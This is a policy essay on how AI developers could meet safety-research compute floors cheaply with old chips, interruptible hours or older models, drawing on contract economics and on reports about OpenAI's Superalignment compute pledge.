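# Meeting AI safety research floors with weaker models and low-priority compute

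## What a safety research floor is and how it can be met cheaply

A safety research floor is a commitment or rule that an AI developer will devote at least a set share or amount of its resources to safety research, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. The resource is usually compute, the processing time of the specialised chips that run AI models. Advocates aim these floors at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Most proposed floors specify only a quantity, as a percentage of compute or money. A developer can therefore meet one through quality dilution, which means using inputs that do less useful work per counted unit, such as an old model or chip time that no other team wants.

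### Where the compute goes

Developers keep their chips in clusters, groups of machines wired together so that many chips can work on one job. The simplest unit for measuring their use is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever the chip's generation or the job's priority. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip.) Some of those hours go to training, in which a model's internal numbers are adjusted using huge amounts of data. A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks. Other hours go to experiments, smaller runs that test a method before it is used in a large one. The rest go mostly to inference, which means running a finished model. Customers pay for part of the inference, and the developer's own staff use another part to write code, produce training data and do research.

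Training runs, experiments and internal inference can all serve safety research, so under any floor somebody has to decide which jobs qualify. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides all compute by purpose into capability research, safety research and customers, and assumes a starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The safety share is close to what Gan's figures from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, suggest. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If everything not sold to customers counts as research, safety got roughly 4 percent of the total. Romeo Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the same 4 percent in a hypothetical but realistic example: 64 percent for capability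 research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse, 4 percent for research with minimal effect on capabilities, 7 percent idle, and 2 percent for customer traffic that feeds back into training.

A floor of 25 percent would mean about six times as much safety compute as now. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 25 percent of that would be about $2.5 billion every three months. Safety research would have to compete with other uses for this compute. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded what it has.

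Compute appeals to the designers of floors because outsiders can check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in a statement that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The statement accompanied Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company began to report how it allocates compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants all frontier developers to publish such a breakdown, with separate entries for AI research, safety research and customers, and to have outside auditors verify it.

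However, it is easier to count chips than to determine what they are used for, and "safety research" has no clear boundary. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring protects against harm, but it is part of normal operations and doesn't necessarily produce new knowledge. If every workload had an overhead of that size and a regulator accepted it as safety research, it would make up a sixth of all compute and meet two thirds of a 25 percent floor. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by putting misuse classifiers in a separate category.

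### The proposals and their units

The oldest of the three main proposals sets the floor in money. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and his co-authors argued that safety and ethical use should receive "at least a third of AI R&D budgets", in Gan's summary of their text. Unlike a floor on total compute, a research budget leaves out the chips that serve customers. Under Gan's assumed split, in which research of both kinds uses 55 percent of compute, a third of research compute would be only about 18 percent of the total. The proposal also counts "ethical use", which includes much that few people would call safety research. As Gan describes it, the proposal doesn't specify a chip generation, model or queue priority. A floor set in money does offer a little protection that one set in hours does not, since an hour on an old chip normally costs less and so fills less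 of the budget.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a more detailed scheme. The US government would require companies to devote "a minimum fraction (e.g., 25%) of their compute" to transparent safety research or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A second minimum, of 70 percent, would go to serving customers, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would instead check that the research is transparent, meaning that the company has published the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

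The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the figure once the rules seemed to work. Its proposal also does not specify the chip generation, model or priority. The group does recognize that its publication rule could make the research less useful, since a company that must publish everything may keep its frontier code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. The experiments would then be less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would therefore allow approved exceptions, for instance for code that would reveal a model's architecture, with further redactions at the auditors' discretion. It does not discuss a similar weakness in the donation option. A company could donate hours on its oldest chips, and an outside nonprofit would presumably have no access to unreleased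 models.

In November 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) tied the same percentage to a measure of capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 threshold rests on a rougher analogy. ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 to 6 billion lost in a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, when the strongest public model scored 169, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. The rise from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, so on these assumptions an AI attack at about 205 could do several hundred billion dollars in damage, about as much as Chernobyl.

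ptd admits that the reckoning is heavily simplified, and that 25 percent so late in the day "seems like a bad joke" beside what other plans ask. The aim is a precedent that companies might actually accept. But the capital cost of a reactor is no guide to how much compute safety researchers could use well, and the demand as worded sets a percentage and a date of sorts, with no chip, model or priority attached. OpenAI's earlier pledge, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, was likewise a bare quantity.

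No law seems to set such a floor as of December 2026. This is an inference from advocates' writing, not a survey of statutes, but they all treat a floor as something not yet established. The AI Futures Project recommends that government and companies pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent, and ptd asks for voluntary commitments or, if those fail, government pressure. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comes closest to providing a legal basis, but Dean and Larsen suggest it only as a starting place for compute disclosures.

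### Four routes to dilution

The first route is to give the safety team an older model. Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with a sample log in which customers use models labelled m5 and m5-mini while someone inside the company runs m6-preview. Suppose the capability teams all have m6-preview and the safety team has m5. An hour of either model on the same chip is one GPU-hour, so both count equally toward the floor. But the safety team is studying a system that the company is about to replace, and if it also uses models to write code and run experiments, it has the weaker assistant. The model lag is the gap between a developer's strongest internal model and the one a given team may use. A lag can also be deliberate policy, and the AI Futures Project suggests one of about nine months for all AI research, ideally with an exception for safety. An auditor could see part of the lag under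 Dean and Larsen's scheme, because companies would log the model behind each inference job, but the model field is blank for research jobs.

The effect of using older chips is easier to quantify. By Nvidia's specifications, the A100, a chip from 2020, does a little under a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as its successor, the H100. If a developer with 75,000 H100s and 25,000 A100s assigns every A100 to safety research and keeps all its chips busy, safety research gets 25 percent of the GPU-hours but less than 10 percent of the arithmetic. A floor on "compute" that specifies no unit would let the developer count this as 25 percent. The usual correction is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents, which express its output as a multiple of one H100's on a chosen measure. Dean and Larsen would require companies to do this and publish the conversion ratios, which would mostly prevent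 them from using older chips to meet a floor with less computation.

A third way to dilute the floor is to fill it with compute time that other teams can take back or do not want. Scheduling software assigns jobs to chips from a queue ordered by priority. Interruptible compute, also called preemptible or spot compute, is cluster time that a higher-priority job can take away at short notice. Long jobs survive interruptions by periodically saving their progress in files called checkpoints. Suppose a safety team saves every hour and loses its chips every three hours. Each interruption destroys half an hour of unsaved work on average, and reloading takes another quarter of an hour. Only two and a quarter of every three hours produce lasting work, or 75 percent, before counting any wait in the queue. Off-peak time, such as the night hours when customers send fewer requests, has a milder version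 of this problem, since work that needs a researcher's attention stops every morning.

Counting idle chips toward the floor is the extreme case. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of compute is idle and 4 percent goes to research with minimal effect on capabilities. A developer that counted its idle time as safety research would nearly triple the safety share without taking compute from other work. But the idle time consists of spares held for breakdowns, machines that are down and new racks not yet started. Only the spares could run a job, and only until another machine broke. Dean and Larsen count idle time separately, and a floor would need the same rule.

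The last way to meet a floor cheaply is to give the safety team compute time that does not suit its work. An experiment on a large model might need 512 chips for a week, with fast links between them because the chips must exchange results at every step of training. If the team instead gets sixty-four separate servers of eight chips each, in different buildings, the number of GPU-hours is the same, about 86,000, but the experiment may run very slowly or not at all. The team can still use the servers for work that splits into independent pieces, such as putting thousands of test questions to a small model, but the hardware limits which research it can do. Short notice has a similar effect, since a team with no job ready can make little use of 512 well-connected chips offered on Friday evening until Monday. Developers may well have such hours to spare. Anthropic warns in its filing, as Gan reports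 it, that if its needs change it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip type and time window of each job. The log would not record queue priority, so an auditor could not tell an hour of interruptible compute from a guaranteed one without inferring the interruptions from the time windows.

### Mislabelling, and dilution without intent

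Dilution means doing real safety research with poor inputs. It differs from mislabelling, in which a developer counts capability work as safety work. Mislabelled work may run on the newest chips with the best model. Most design effort so far has addressed mislabelling. Alek Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to escape the label, and they would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than the reverse. Dean and Larsen go further and count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. They would also publish descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities share.

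These checks do little about dilution. A reader of thirty project descriptions could confirm that all of them were about safety and still not know whether the teams had waited three weeks for chips. Publication may even make dilution worse. According to the AI Futures Project, publication helps expose capability work disguised as safety research, but it also encourages companies to keep their best code away from safety teams.

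Dilution can also happen without any intent to cheat. When demand for chips exceeds supply, jobs are usually prioritized by urgency and revenue. Customers notice a slow reply within seconds, and a stalled training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle and can delay a product launch. A safety experiment often has no launch date, and delaying it by a day costs the company nothing that appears in its accounts. An engineer who sets priorities on these grounds, with no view about safety, will give the safety team interruptible hours and leftover fragments of capacity, and the quarterly total may still come to 25 percent.

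## Theory: why a quota on quantity lowers quality

An engineer who gives the safety team whatever hours nobody else wants is solving a cost-minimization problem, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a rule obliges a developer to supply H counted hours of compute to safety research each month. The cluster offers several kinds of hour. Each kind has an opportunity cost c, which is what the hour would have earned or produced in its best other use, and a productivity q, which is the useful safety research it yields. If h is the number of hours supplied of each kind, the developer's problem is to

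minimize c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … subject to h₁ + h₂ + … ≥ H.

The solution is to use all the hours of the kind with the lowest opportunity cost, then move to the kind with the next lowest, and stop when the total reaches H.

Productivity does not appear in this problem, but it is related to cost, because the opportunity cost of an hour mostly reflects how productive it is in other work. A new chip earns more from customers than an old one because it does more arithmetic, and a safety experiment could use the same arithmetic. A developer that meets the floor with its cheapest hours therefore tends to use its least productive ones. If cost and productivity were unrelated, cheap hours would be as good on average as expensive ones, and leaving productivity out would do little harm. The argument also assumes that the developer treats the floor purely as a cost. A developer that wanted the research for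 its own sake would supply better hours than the rule demands.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 600,000 new-chip hours and 400,000 old-chip hours a month. An old chip does 0.4 of a new chip's work, so the total is equivalent to 760,000 new-chip hours. To the developer, an hour on a new chip is worth $6 and an hour on an old one $2.40, which is the same price per unit of work. Lending an old chip to the safety team on interruptible terms costs only $1.50 an hour. We assume that the useful fraction, the share of that interruptible time that produces lasting work, is 0.7.

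A floor of 20 percent of raw hours requires 200,000 hours. The developer could supply them in several ways:

| How the developer supplies 200,000 hours | Monthly cost | New-chip equivalents of useful work | Share of the cluster's 760,000 | Cost per equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each chip type | $912,000 | 152,000 | 20% | $6.00 |
| Old chips, guaranteed | $480,000 | 80,000 | 10.5% | $6.00 |
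| Old chips, interruptible | $300,000 | 56,000 | 7.4% | $5.36 |
| Old chips, interruptible, with a model half as productive | $300,000 | 28,000 | 3.7% | $10.71 |

All four satisfy the floor. By choosing interruptible old chips over an even share of the cluster, the developer saves $612,000 a month, about two thirds of the cost, and can still report 20 percent. Only $36,000 of the saving comes from efficiency, because interruptible hours are slightly cheaper per unit of useful work. The other $576,000 is the value of the 96,000 equivalents that the safety team no longer gets.

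### Effort moves to what is counted

The general version of this result comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the paper's model, an employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. The more attention the worker gives one task, the harder it is to attend to the others, so rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality if quality is hard to measure.

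For two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, they derive the best rate of pay for measured performance:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe the curvature of the worker's cost of effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, so a more valuable unmeasured task lowers the numerator, and so lowers the best reward for the measured task. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best reward is zero or negative.

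Their first proposition covers an extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention away from care, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. This assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus and that the employer can direct that work freely.

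Under a safety research floor, hours are the measured task and their quality is the unmeasured one. The parallel with a piece rate is inexact, because a piece rate rewards every additional unit, whereas a floor requires only a fixed number. But a floor can still leave the safety team with less useful compute than it would have had without one. Suppose the invented developer is willing to spend $300,000 a month on safety compute whether or not there is a rule. Without a rule, it could give the team 50,000 new-chip hours. Under the floor, the same money has to cover 200,000 hours, and only interruptible old chips are cheap enough. If the useful fraction of those hours is 0.7, the team gets the equivalent of 56,000 new-chip hours, slightly more than without the rule. If the fraction is 0.5, it gets the equivalent of 40,000, a fifth less for the same spending.

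Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A cap on capability research works in the second way. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, which would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, a new chip would have fewer profitable uses, so the developer would lose less by giving it up. Safety research would still have to compete with customers for the chip. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, and they do not conclude that quantity targets are useless.

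### Quality that a contract leaves open

Measurement is not the only obstacle. A regulator might know perfectly well that a safety team has poor hours and still have no rule to enforce. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analyse this situation for governments that hire private firms, with prisons as their main example. The operator of a private prison can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), for instance because the operator hires fewer or cheaper guards, and the contract is too vague to forbid it. For society as a whole, the operator should continue until

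c′(e) − b′(e) = 1,

where 1 is the cost of another unit of effort. But the operator bears none of the loss in quality and continues until c′(e) = 1, which means cutting too much. It also puts too little effort into improving quality, since it has to bargain with the government for payment and keeps only half of the gain.

The three economists note that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. A floor that specifies hours but not the chip, model or priority is a very incomplete one. The developer keeps the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which the economists call the residual control rights.

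In the worked example, switching to interruptible old chips saves $612,000 but destroys useful work worth $576,000, or 94 percent of the saving, if each equivalent is worth $6. Hart and colleagues find private control most harmful when cost cutting damages quality almost as much as it saves money, as it does here, and private operators are not much better at improving quality. With the weaker model, the loss rises to $744,000, which is more than the saving, a case that Hart and colleagues' assumptions rule out. The $6 figure is also probably too low, because it is what the developer could have earned from the compute elsewhere, and anyone who wants a floor presumably thinks additional safety research is worth more than that to society.

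Competition can correct the problem when buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, because a supplier that cuts quality then has to accept a lower price. A safety team is well placed to judge the quality of its compute, but no other supplier has access to the same unreleased models. The floor exists for the public's benefit, but the public can neither judge the quality of the compute nor switch suppliers.

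### Per-unit taxes and per-unit minimums

In 1976, the economist Yoram Barzel studied the opposite of a quantity floor, a fixed tax on each unit sold. As *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution* explains, Barzel treated quantity as one attribute of a good, alongside others such as taste or durability. A fixed tax per unit applies to quantity but not to the other attributes, so buyers and sellers tend to move toward fewer, better units.

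In the worked example, a new-chip hour at $6 costs four times as much as an interruptible old-chip hour at $1.50. A tax of $1 on every hour raises the prices to $7 and $2.50, so the new chip now costs only 2.8 times as much. The tax has unintentionally made quality relatively cheaper.

A minimum number of hours has the opposite effect. Each hour earns the developer the same credit toward the floor, whether the hour is good or bad. If the credit is worth $1, the net cost falls to $5 for a new-chip hour and $0.50 for an old-chip hour, so the new chip costs ten times as much as the old one. In the example the credit is worth $1.50, because that is what the developer pays to add one more hour to the count. An interruptible old-chip hour is then effectively free, while a new-chip hour still costs $4.50.

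A floor on spending is more like a tax by value, which leaves the relative prices of good and bad units unchanged. In the invented cluster, a 20 percent floor makes the developer give up $912,000 of compute whichever hours it picks. The floor protects quality only if the accounts price each hour at its opportunity cost, and they may well not. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that most accounting systems value assets from historical cost and a fixed depreciation schedule. If the books put an old-chip hour at $2.40 when the developer would lose only $1.50 by lending it out, old chips are again the cheap way to meet the floor.

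### What happens in a model of AI compute

Gan's model deals with AI compute directly, but its assumptions rule out dilution. All compute is identical and belongs to a single stock that doubles every six months. A regulator sets the shares that go to research and to customers. It wants to minimize the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Gan assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the shares, and that the one developer carrying out the plan has no aims of its own.

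Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). How fast the stock grows depends on the safety share s, relative to its growth at the starting share of 5 percent:

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

Half of the learning comes from studying models that developers have already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, so a safety team needs four times the compute to double that half of the learning.

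Gan mainly asks who should give up compute when safety gets more. The answer depends largely on how much of the compute could serve customers once capability research is finished. In the baseline, if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of it, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less for the same reduction in danger. Otherwise, taking it from customers sacrifices less. If customers give up the compute at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The 75 percent is a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the change is the useful result.

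Gan doesn't consider the case where an hour of safety compute is worth less than other hours, but the same formulas apply. In the worked example, interruptible old chips reduced a 20 percent share to 7.4 percent. The same chips would reduce a 14.8 percent share to 5.4 percent, almost the starting share. Safety knowledge would grow 2 percent faster than at the start instead of 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 74 percent. If the team also had the half-as-productive model, its effective share would be 2.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe about 81 percent, higher than before the policy began.

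These figures assume that the original 5 percent was full quality and that the developer dilutes all of its safety compute, including that 5 percent. They also hold the pace of capability research fixed, which is a generous assumption because most of the output the safety team loses goes to other users of the cluster. If capability researchers get it, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

A weaker model might also reduce what a safety team learns from work that needs little compute. In Gan's model, this corresponds to lower productivity of safety research as a whole. Slowing capability research in that model gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level of capability. The first effect is larger in the baseline, but if productivity falls below about 16 percent of its baseline level, the second outweighs it and slower progress by itself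 increases the risk. Very low-quality safety research would therefore weaken one of the main arguments for slowing down.

Early research is also more valuable, because the knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come. Gan's best customer-funded plan puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at first and reduces the share later. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for a constant share that costs customers the same. A floor that averages hours over a year counts early and late hours equally, so a developer can also skimp on quality by delaying the research.

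### When cheap compute is the right choice

Some safety work, such as putting test questions to a small model, runs well on cheap compute because the team can rerun any piece lost to an interruption. The useful fraction for such work may be close to 1. An interruptible old-chip hour then yields 0.4 of an equivalent for $1.50, or $3.75 per equivalent, so running the job on new chips at $6 would waste money.

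A regulator can set a higher floor for the same money if developers fill it with cheaper hours. For the $912,000 that an even share of the cluster costs, the developer could supply all 400,000 old-chip hours on interruptible terms and another 52,000 hours on new chips, or 45 percent of raw hours. These hours would provide 212,000 equivalents if all the work on the old chips tolerated interruption, and 164,000 if the useful fraction were 0.7, compared with 152,000 from the even share. A regulator who expected developers to choose the cheapest hours could set the raw floor at 44 percent and, at that lower fraction, get the original 152,000 equivalents for $840,000. Hart and colleagues similarly argue that private contractors' strong incentive to cut costs is an advantage when the cuts do little damage to quality.

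Switching to cheaper hours is efficient if the proportional loss in productivity, measured on the safety work that needs doing, is smaller than the proportional saving in cost. If the loss is larger, the switch is dilution. In the example, an interruptible old-chip hour costs a quarter as much as a new-chip hour, so it has to do at least a quarter as much useful work. Since an old chip does 0.4 of a new chip's work, the break-even useful fraction is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. The interruptible hour is slightly better value than the new-chip hour at a useful fraction of 0.7, but worse value at 0.5 or with the weaker model.

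The saving must also go back into safety research. Interruptible hours at a useful fraction of 0.7 pass the first test, and yet the team's useful compute falls from 152,000 to 56,000 equivalents, because the developer supplies the same number of hours and keeps the money. A regulator could check both conditions at once by imagining that the safety team had $912,000 to spend on hours at their opportunity cost. If the team would choose the cheap hours and get at least as much research done, cheap compute suits the work. If the team would have bought something else, or gets fewer useful hours than its money would buy, the developer is diluting the floor. (A floor on quality-weighted hours would build part of this test into the rule.)

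A team's plans adapt to the compute it has. Researchers who have had only old, interruptible chips for two years will probably have stopped proposing experiments that need anything better. The useful fraction for their current projects may then be near 1, and the developer could argue that the cheap hours suit them. The fair comparison is with the research they would have planned with a free choice of compute, which is harder to observe.

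Theory can predict which way a cost-minimizing developer will move, but not how much research is lost. The loss depends on productivity in actual safety work, and the figures in the example are assumptions. If most safety questions had the same answers for last year's model as for this year's, using the older model would set back the team's research very little. The ideal measurement would be the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed danger, which Gan lists among the data needed to test the theoretical model. Measuring differences in productivity between models, chips and queue priorities is more practical, and small differences can matter. If the useful fraction were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the interruptible hours in the example would no longer be worth their price.

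## Testimony and disclosures from AI companies

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time to one branch of safety research. OpenAI specified only the quantity, so by the argument above it had a reason to meet the promise with its cheapest compute hours. The promise did not provide for an audit, and most of what outsiders know about the result comes from people who worked on the research and later talked to reporters.

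### The pledge

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike would lead a new team, Superalignment, to work on aligning systems much smarter than humans, and they hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

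Sutskever and Leike's plan needed a lot of compute. They wanted to build an automated researcher, an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then run it at a very large scale. They would also use some models to help judge the work of others, search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the checks caught them. The searches are mostly inference, which runs tolerably on old chips, but training large misaligned models on leftover hardware is much harder. The plan did not depend on early access to unreleased models, because they thought they could study many of the problems with "today's models".

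OpenAI set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for its new alignment team. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Some of that compute may not have been new. Leike also said that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, and the compute they already used could presumably count toward the 20 percent.

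In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article on OpenAI in The New Yorker, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* reprints its passage on the team. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the pledge at more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them it was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company gets that benefit as soon as it publishes the percentage, whatever hardware it supplies later.

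### What the 20 percent left undefined

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but it did not say how it would spread this over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, cites a person familiar with the team who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the figure. According to this person, the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

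These readings differ a great deal, but the fixed base matters even more. Suppose OpenAI's total compute tripled every year after the pledge, which is a little slower than the growth in Anthropic's compute spending that You reports. Each reading then gives the following share of the company's total compute:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
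| 20 percent of the 2023 base every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 base every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 percent of the base for three years, then 15.5 percent | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

On these assumptions, even the most generous reading of the pledge would require about 2 percent of OpenAI's compute over the four years. A pledge of 20 percent of current compute would require ten times as much.

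A fixed base can also lower the quality of the compute set aside for safety. If OpenAI took "the compute we've secured to date" to mean particular chips, it could literally meet its commitment by reserving a fifth of them, even as they fell further behind the rest of its hardware every year. The safety team would end up with old chips without anyone having decided to give it old ones.

### Refused requests

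Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. In posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He co-led the team and spoke on the record, so he is the strongest witness on the shortage, though he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. In the posts that Kahn quotes, he doesn't mention which chips the team had.

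Kahn's report came out four days after Leike's posts and draws on about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reset each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said that the regular budget gave Superalignment far less than 20 percent and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

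This testimony describes too little compute. The refused flex requests may also be evidence of low priority, since a researcher who had an idea in the second week of a quarter might have had to wait eleven weeks for the next budget. But the sources did not say how often other teams' flex requests succeeded. If OpenAI was refusing nearly every team, the safety team had the same queue priority as the others, and all of them were short of chips.

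One source said the shortage of chips stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's flagship at the time. At least on that project, the team does not seem to have suffered much from model lag, even though it was short of chips.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute problems started. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the sources said he was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts may be right, but they suggest different causes. If the company allocated chips by revenue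 and urgency, one would expect a shortage from the start. A shortage that began after the board fight looks more like the result of losing an advocate, which a company could fix without changing how it counts compute.

### The oldest cluster

Of these accounts, only the New Yorker article is directly about poor-quality compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team, unnamed in the passage that thezvi reprints, added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

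If this is accurate, the team's share of useful compute was probably smaller than the 1 to 2 percent suggests. An A100 does a little under a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, by the ratio given earlier. If the figure counts raw hours, and three quarters of those hours were on A100s and the rest on H100s, the team got about half as much arithmetic as it would have from the same number of hours on H100s. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because the researcher named no chips or dates and the four people did not say how they measured the share. They may have already adjusted for the difference between chips, in which case this discount would count it twice.

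Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Its denial is printed after the claim about reserving hardware for profit, and it is unclear whether the company also denies that the team's compute was mostly on the oldest cluster. The team could have been given the worst chips even if OpenAI did not reserve the best ones for profit. For example, a company might use its newest cluster for one large training run, which needs the fast links between that cluster's chips, and send every small research team to older machines.

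Old chips might also have suited part of the work, since experiments in which weak models supervise stronger ones involve many small models, which old chips can handle well enough. But a team whose requests for more chips were repeatedly refused, and whose larger ideas stalled, would probably not have chosen hours on old chips if it could have spent the value of those hours as it liked.

Leike raised the shortage with Murati. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

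### Which safety work the pledge covered

OpenAI later replied to such reports that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company. In the summer of 2024, Altman described a commitment of at least 20 percent of computing resources to company-wide safety efforts. On that reading, one team's getting 1 or 2 percent of compute does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

The original announcement partly supports him. Sutskever and Leike called the new team the "chief basic research bet" but wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute". Kahn describes the pledge as a promise to give the team itself 20 percent, which is a narrower reading than the wording requires. But the announcement also limits what counts toward the pledge. The compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI described this effort as an addition to its existing safety work, which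 included making current models such as ChatGPT safer and reducing misuse, disinformation and bias. A company-wide total that includes this existing work counts more than the 2023 text covers.

The most natural reading, which lies between these two, is that OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment work by any team. Checking that promise would require knowing how much compute other teams used for alignment, but the four people's estimate covers only the Superalignment team.

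The wide reading would make the pledge very easy to keep. OpenAI's compute has grown fast for three years, so its safety monitoring alone, at up to a sixth of the company's compute in 2026, could use many times as much as a fifth of its 2023 total.

OpenAI could also defend itself on the timing. If its compute had grown to between one and three times the July 2023 base, then 1 to 2 percent of the total was 1 to 6 percent of the base. That is far below 20 percent a year, but not clearly below 5 percent. The four years run until July 2027, so if the pledge lets OpenAI provide most of the compute at the end of that period, it isn't due yet. But if Farrow and Marantz report Murati's answer correctly, she did not say that the team was on schedule or that other teams were using the rest of the 20 percent. She said that the promise was unrealistic, which suggests that she did not think OpenAI was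 keeping it on any reading.

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models still in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. Staff who test an unreleased model must have access to it, so they had no model lag on that work. Safety teams in the same company can therefore have very different access, and a team preparing a product for launch is likely to have better access than one with a four-year research plan.

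### What one company's case can support

The evidence that Superalignment got too little compute is fairly strong. Leike said so under his own name, about six people told Kahn the same, and four people gave Farrow and Marantz a figure. These groups probably overlap, since the team was small. The evidence that the compute was of poor quality is much weaker. It is a remark by one unnamed researcher, published almost two years after OpenAI disbanded the team, with no allocation records to support it.

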